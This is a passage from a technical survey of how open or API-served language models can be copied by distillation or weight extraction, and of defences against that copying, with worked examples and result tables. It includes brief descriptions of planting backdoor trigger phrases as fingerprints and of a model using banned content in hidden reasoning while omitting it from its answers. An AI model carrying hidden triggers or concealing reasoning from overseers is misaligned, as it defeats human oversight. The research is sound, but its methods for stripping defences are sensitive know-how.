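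When the API shows raw logits of 2 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa", the hidden tokens "floor" and "moon" could have a combined probability of up to 0.35. If the base model gives "floor" a logit of 0 and "moon" a logit of −2, and ρ is 1, the logit for "floor" could still be as high as 1, but the logit for "moon" can't be above −1. The maximum combined probability then falls to 0.23.

The table shows the greatest possible distance between two probability distributions that both fit what the attacker sees. It gives the average for Nie and colleagues' maths model when the API reveals 20 raw logits.

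| What the attacker assumes | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the base model | 0.908 |
| No hidden logit rose by more than 5 | 0.752 |
| No hidden logit rose by more than 2 | 0.573 |
| No hidden logit rose by more than 1 | 0.492 |

The drop from 0.908 to 0.492 depends on an assumption that was false for this model. Its fine-tuning was heavy, and the largest rise at a typical position was 4.25. Even a limit of 5 was too low at 21% of positions. An attacker who relied on these limits could therefore rule out the correct probabilities, and couldn't check the assumption for the hidden tokens without seeing their scores. Nie and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable only for lighter fine-tuning.

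The calculation also assumes an API that returns raw logits. With ordinary logprobs, the attacker already knows the total hidden probability, which averaged 0.176 for the same model. The base model could help them guess how that probability is divided among the hidden tokens, but the large improvement in the table doesn't apply.

Knowing the base model can help much more if the company changed only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues cite an attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) on models with a public main body and a private final layer. The attacker runs prompts through the public part and gets the exact hidden vectors, which removes the unknown matrix G. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hidden vectors for prompts A and B were (1, 2) and (3, 1), and token 1 had logits of 1 and 3. If its row of W is (*a*, *b*), then

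a + 2b = 1

3a + b = 3

The solution is (1, 0), which is the true row. The attacker still needs the API's logits, so withholding them would help here. If the company also fine-tuned the earlier layers, the public model's hidden vectors would only approximate those of the company's model.

The base model may lack the skill the company wants to protect. Nie and colleagues' base model could solve very few of the maths problems, so an attacker would still have to get the skill from the API's worked answers.

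### Publishing one model and hiding another

OpenAI publishes the full reasoning of gpt-oss but hides the raw reasoning of its API models. It advises developers not to show gpt-oss's reasoning directly to users, because the reasoning may contain false or harmful statements, or information the model was told to leave out of its answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instructions banned the number five in any form, and the model used it repeatedly in its reasoning but not in its answers.

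For gpt-oss, this is only advice, and a developer can ignore it. OpenAI didn't train the models to make their reasoning look acceptable, and it made the reasoning available partly because it hopes researchers will use the unedited text to develop ways of detecting deception and misuse.

The two policies are compatible, because the gpt-oss weights don't let anyone compute a different model's reasoning. But the open models can make the API's hidden reasoning less valuable to a copier. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o4-mini, an API model with hidden reasoning, and says that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o4-mini on the main reasoning tests. After August 2025, a copier could generate as much reasoning of roughly that quality as they liked on their own hardware.

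OpenAI's current API models are much stronger than gpt-oss, so their reasoning still contains things that a copier can't get from the open model. But gpt-oss might help a copier reconstruct that reasoning. Trace Inversion requires a model with visible reasoning to train the inverter, and gpt-oss provides examples from the same developer. It isn't known whether these would work better than examples from DeepSeek-R1, since models trained in similar ways may still solve problems differently.

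## Protections that could travel with the weights

A developer who publishes a model can't control what its users compute, but might be able to alter the weights before release so that the model makes a poor teacher. Every downloaded copy would then include the protection. But users can also inspect and retrain any of the weights.

### Nasty teachers

In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained image classifiers they called "nasty teachers" to give the right answer the highest probability but scramble the probabilities of the wrong answers.

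They start with an ordinary trained network, freeze it, and train a second network to minimise

error on the correct labels − ω × τ² × KL(nasty teacher, ordinary network)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities at temperature τ. The minus sign rewards the nasty teacher for disagreeing with the ordinary network, and ω sets the strength of that reward. In the example "The cat sat on the", a nasty teacher might give "mat" 0.50, "moon" 0.48 and the other tokens almost nothing. Its first choice is still correct, but a student trained on these probabilities learns to rate "moon" almost as highly as "mat".

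On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the nasty teacher was right 77.42% of the time, compared with 77.44% for the ordinary network. Across three image datasets, its students scored between 1.7 and 67.6 percentage points lower than students trained without a teacher.

In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) soon got around the defence, recovering most of the lost accuracy using only the teacher's outputs. One of their methods raises the temperature to flatten the false peaks, then mixes in the correct label to restore the right answer's lead. The other trains a chain of models, each to produce outputs unlike those of the one before, and averages their outputs so that the false peaks partly cancel. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three small networks.

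| Student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, averaged chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 71.01 | 71.06 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 74.04 | 75.23 |
| Plain CNN | 58.38 | 62.35 | 58.62 | 61.21 | 61.31 |

Someone with the weights probably has an easier way. Ma, Chen and colleagues compared the two networks' internal features and concluded that nasty training mainly changes the last layer. In their CIFAR-10 model, that layer turns 512 numbers into 10 scores, so it has only 5,120 weights, not counting any constants. Someone with the weights could discard that layer and train a new one on labelled photos. Jandial and colleagues left the study of attackers who have the weights to future work.

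A student can also train on only the teacher's top answer, known as a hard label. This avoids the false peaks, and the nasty teacher's top answers are about as accurate as an ordinary teacher's, but the student loses any useful information in the other scores.

The method doesn't transfer easily to language models because they usually sample from their probabilities, whereas a classifier reports its top class. A language model that gave "moon" a probability of 0.48 would write it almost half the time.

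### Making the scores uninformative

Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, try to leave the student nothing extra to learn, instead of teaching it something false. If a teacher gives every cat photo the same list of probabilities, the list reveals no more than the label "cat". Their measure of how far a teacher is from this ideal is the conditional mutual information, or CMI:

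CMI = average of KL(probabilities for an image, average probabilities for its class)

Suppose one cat photo gets 0.99 for cat, 0.009 for lynx and 0.001 for dog, and a second gets the same numbers with lynx and dog swapped. The CMI of this pair is 0.0037. But a copier can raise the temperature to 2 by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The CMI is then 0.0148, four times as high. Ye and colleagues therefore train the teacher against the worst case for each class:

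error on the correct labels + λ × (highest CMI at any temperature in a chosen range)

They call a teacher undistillable if none of its students does better than one trained without a teacher, on the correct labels with label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability to the other classes. They tested eight teacher–student pairs on three image datasets with seven distillation methods, including Jandial and colleagues' high-temperature method. No student of a CMI-trained teacher beat this label-smoothing baseline. Every other defence they tested, including nasty teachers, failed against at least one method.

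The margins were small. For one pair on CIFAR-100, the baseline student scored 78.76%, the best student of a nasty teacher 79.26%, and the best student of the CMI-trained teacher 78.64%. In all eight pairs, the best student of the CMI-trained teacher came within 0.3 points of the baseline. The defence removed a modest benefit without harming the teacher, whose accuracy rose from 77.81% to 78.72% in the example above.

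The definition also favours the defender, because the baseline student already has the correct labels. In an attack called Knockoff Nets, the copier trains a student on the teacher's predictions for images the copier chooses. That student reached 65.88% accuracy in the same example. This counts as a failure under the definition, but a copier with no labelled photos might find it good enough.

Ye and colleagues' definition treats the teacher as a black box, so it doesn't cover someone who has the weights and fine-tunes the model on ordinary labels before distilling it. Fine-tuning might bring back the variation that the training removed. They also have no formal proof that the model is undistillable, and they leave language models for future work. Hard labels are a more serious problem there, because a language model's hard labels are the text it writes, and the earlier experiments with written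 answers showed that text can transfer most of a skill without any scores.

### Retraining a language model's last layer

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) alter the text itself, and they claim that this protects a model even after its weights become public. They retrain only the last layer, W, rewarding correct text and probabilities that differ from those of a small stand-in student. The second reward applies only to the reasoning, so the final answer should stay correct. The retrained model typically writes hesitant reasoning with redundant checks.

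Their 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and lost 2.4 on ARC, a set of science questions. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma student lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on a test of common sense. (The paper is inconsistent about the baseline. In one place it is a student of the unprotected teacher, and in another it is the student before any distillation.)

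Using only hard labels doesn't get around this defence, because the damage is in the generated text, but someone with the weights can probably remove it. Li and colleagues froze everything before W, so the defence didn't change the hidden vectors, and a new W can be trained on ordinary text. The defence took 100 training steps of 128 examples each, or 12,800 examples, and removing it may not take much more. Some models also use one matrix both to read tokens and to score them. If the developer altered only the scoring copy, the original W would still be in the file.

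Li and colleagues' experiments give the copier only the teacher's outputs, so they don't test the claim about public weights. There is some reason to doubt that claim. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A little more fine-tuning can restore the capabilities that the wrapper hides.

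*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a newer defence that again runs on the provider's servers. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced DOGe, they found stray translated words in its output. Their defence instead adds a "style" vector to the model's internal values while it answers a suspected copier. One style makes the model follow a wrong path before correcting itself, and another fills the answer with jargon. A secret key helps choose the style for each request. Someone running the model on their own computer would leave the vector out.

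### A matrix that transforms the logits

In February 2026, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, applied the CMI idea to language models. They leave the teacher's weights alone and pass its logits, *z*, through an extra matrix:

z′ = (I + AB)z

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A has one row per token and 32 columns, and B has 32 rows and one column per token. Together, A and B contain about 0.1% as many weights as the model.

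The training aims to keep the correct next token likely and to make the transformed logits update a surrogate student's weights in a different direction than the original logits would. By the end, the angle between the two updates was about 101 degrees, so the update from the transformed logits slightly opposed the one from the original logits.

Fang and colleagues prove that the matrix can't increase the CMI. But it may not reduce it either, because an invertible matrix loses no information, and I + AB is invertible except in special cases. Anyone who has A and B can recover the original logits:

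z = z′ − A(I + BA)⁻¹Bz′

The only matrix to invert here, I + BA, is 32 × 32, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

The four-token example works the same way with one column instead of 32. Suppose the transformation adds the logit of "mat" to the logit of "moon". The original logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 2, 1, 0 and 1, so "moon" now looks as likely as "sofa". Subtracting the logit of "mat" from the logit of "moon" restores the −1.

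If the developer ships the matrix as a separate step, the holder can skip that step without needing the formula. The developer could instead multiply the matrix into the last layer and publish only the product, (I + AB)W, so that the holder can't read off A and B. But this doesn't change the hidden vectors, so the holder can train a new last layer, as with DOGe. If the developer has ever published the original W, the holder can put it back.

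The next table shows how well the matrix worked against copiers who couldn't remove it. The figures are percentage accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over four distillation methods. The "solutions only" students trained on the dataset's worked solutions. The others also used the teacher's logits.

| Student | Solutions only | Original logits | Transformed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
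| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 63.0 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 46.5 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 24.8 | 21.5 |

The average loss was 4.5 points. A copier who noticed the problem could ignore the logits and train on the solutions alone, which would reduce the loss to about 2.4 points. The two Llama students would have scored higher with solutions alone even if the teacher had been unprotected. On MATH-500, a harder maths test, the defence also lowered the teacher's score by 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%.

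This method has no obvious users, because it protects full logits, which commercial APIs don't normally return. Open models do give users full logits, but those users can remove the protection.

### Making the model expensive to change

Since retraining is the main threat to these defences, a developer might try to make retraining harder. Simple tricks don't work. For example, a developer could insert a badly behaved matrix between two linear layers and cancel it with its inverse, so that the model computes the same function but is harder to train. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, show that an attacker can multiply the two layers together, which cancels the inserted matrix, and then split the product cleanly into two layers. They also see a problem with using training to find weights that resist training, because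 the attacker can compute the same gradients as the defender.

Their own method, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference in memory use between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but training normally requires storing them all or recomputing them later. Sakamoto and colleagues replace each of the model's feed-forward blocks with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers that computes nearly the same function with a similar number of weights. Running the chain is fairly efficient, but training through it takes far more memory.

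When Qwen3-0.6B was locked and fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, reaching its best result took at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic as reaching the same result with the ordinary model. It never matched the ordinary model's best result. The lock also makes the model less accurate and slower for honest users. The locked model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the strongest lock made the model take 22% longer to read a 32,000-token text, and more than twice as long to read the same amount of text in 1,024-token pieces.

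The lock wouldn't protect DOGe or Fang and colleagues' matrix, because the holder can train a new last layer using only the hidden vectors, which come from running the model forwards. This training doesn't need the computationally demanding backward pass through the thin layers.

Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop an attacker who has the resources to distil a comparable new model from the locked one's outputs. An attacker can also turn the thin layers back into ordinary blocks, using roughly the same resources as it took to lock the model. Only one person would have to do this, because they could then publish the unlocked weights.

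### Marks that help prove copying

A developer who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that a model was copied. For example, the developer can train a backdoor into the model before release, so that a secret phrase produces an unusual reply. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it probably came from the original. An exact copy of the file keeps the backdoor, but fine-tuning might weaken it, particularly if the holder guesses what kind of mark to look for.

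Backdoors can also pass to students. *Inherited or Learned?* found that students trained only on a teacher's text picked up some of its hidden behaviour, although the Llama student picked up so little that it would be much weaker evidence of copying than the Qwen student. The paper measured what students inherit, and a copier trying to remove the backdoor might leave less of it.

Many other marks depend on the provider's servers. A watermark that favours certain tokens during sampling disappears when someone who holds the weights does the sampling, unless the developer has trained the preference for those tokens into the weights. Mazeika and colleagues found a way to alter the scores in each API reply so that a student model trained on them acquires a hidden watermark. They contrast this with an earlier scheme that gives wrong answers to a small share of queries, because a copier can look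 for those answers in their training data, where the new mark doesn't appear. But someone who holds the weights gets the unaltered scores, so their student model wouldn't acquire the mark.

The subspace that contains all of a model's logits can still serve as a fingerprint for an unmodified copy, but it can't reveal distillation, because a student model has its own last layer and therefore its own subspace.

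A developer can also give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights. If Meta had done this when it shared the first LLaMA models with approved researchers, it might have been able to tell whose copy leaked. But two recipients could find the differences by comparing their files. The method is no use for a public download, where everyone gets the same file.

### What licences permit

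Licences for open models differ in whether they allow distillation. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 licence banned using the model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family. The 2024 Llama 3.1 licence lifted that ban but requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows distillation. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict training on outputs.

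Sakamoto and colleagues point out that a licence gives legal protection but no technical enforcement. To use Meta's naming rule against a copier, for example, Meta would first have to find the student model and show that it had learned from Llama. A surviving backdoor could help Meta do this. Even then, a copier who had trained on Llama outputs posted online by someone else might argue that they never accepted the licence.

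### Encrypted weights and secure hardware

Secure hardware can stop the owner of a computer from reading a model that runs on it. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key. A protected processor in the owner's machine produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. If that is the approved program, the developer releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights in memory that the owner can't read.

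Output limits work again under this arrangement. The approved program can withhold logits, delete the reasoning or add noise generated from a secret key, and the customer can't skip those steps. If the program needs a new key each month, the developer can also cut off a customer by refusing to send one.

But the customer no longer has open weights. They can't inspect the model, fine-tune it or run it in other software unless the approved program lets them. They have only black-box access to a model in their own building. This may suit a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site, but it gives up most of what researchers want from an open model. The customer can also still collect the model's answers and train a student model on them. And if anyone breaks the hardware's protection, they can extract and publish the weights, and the developer can't restore the protection on the published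 copies.
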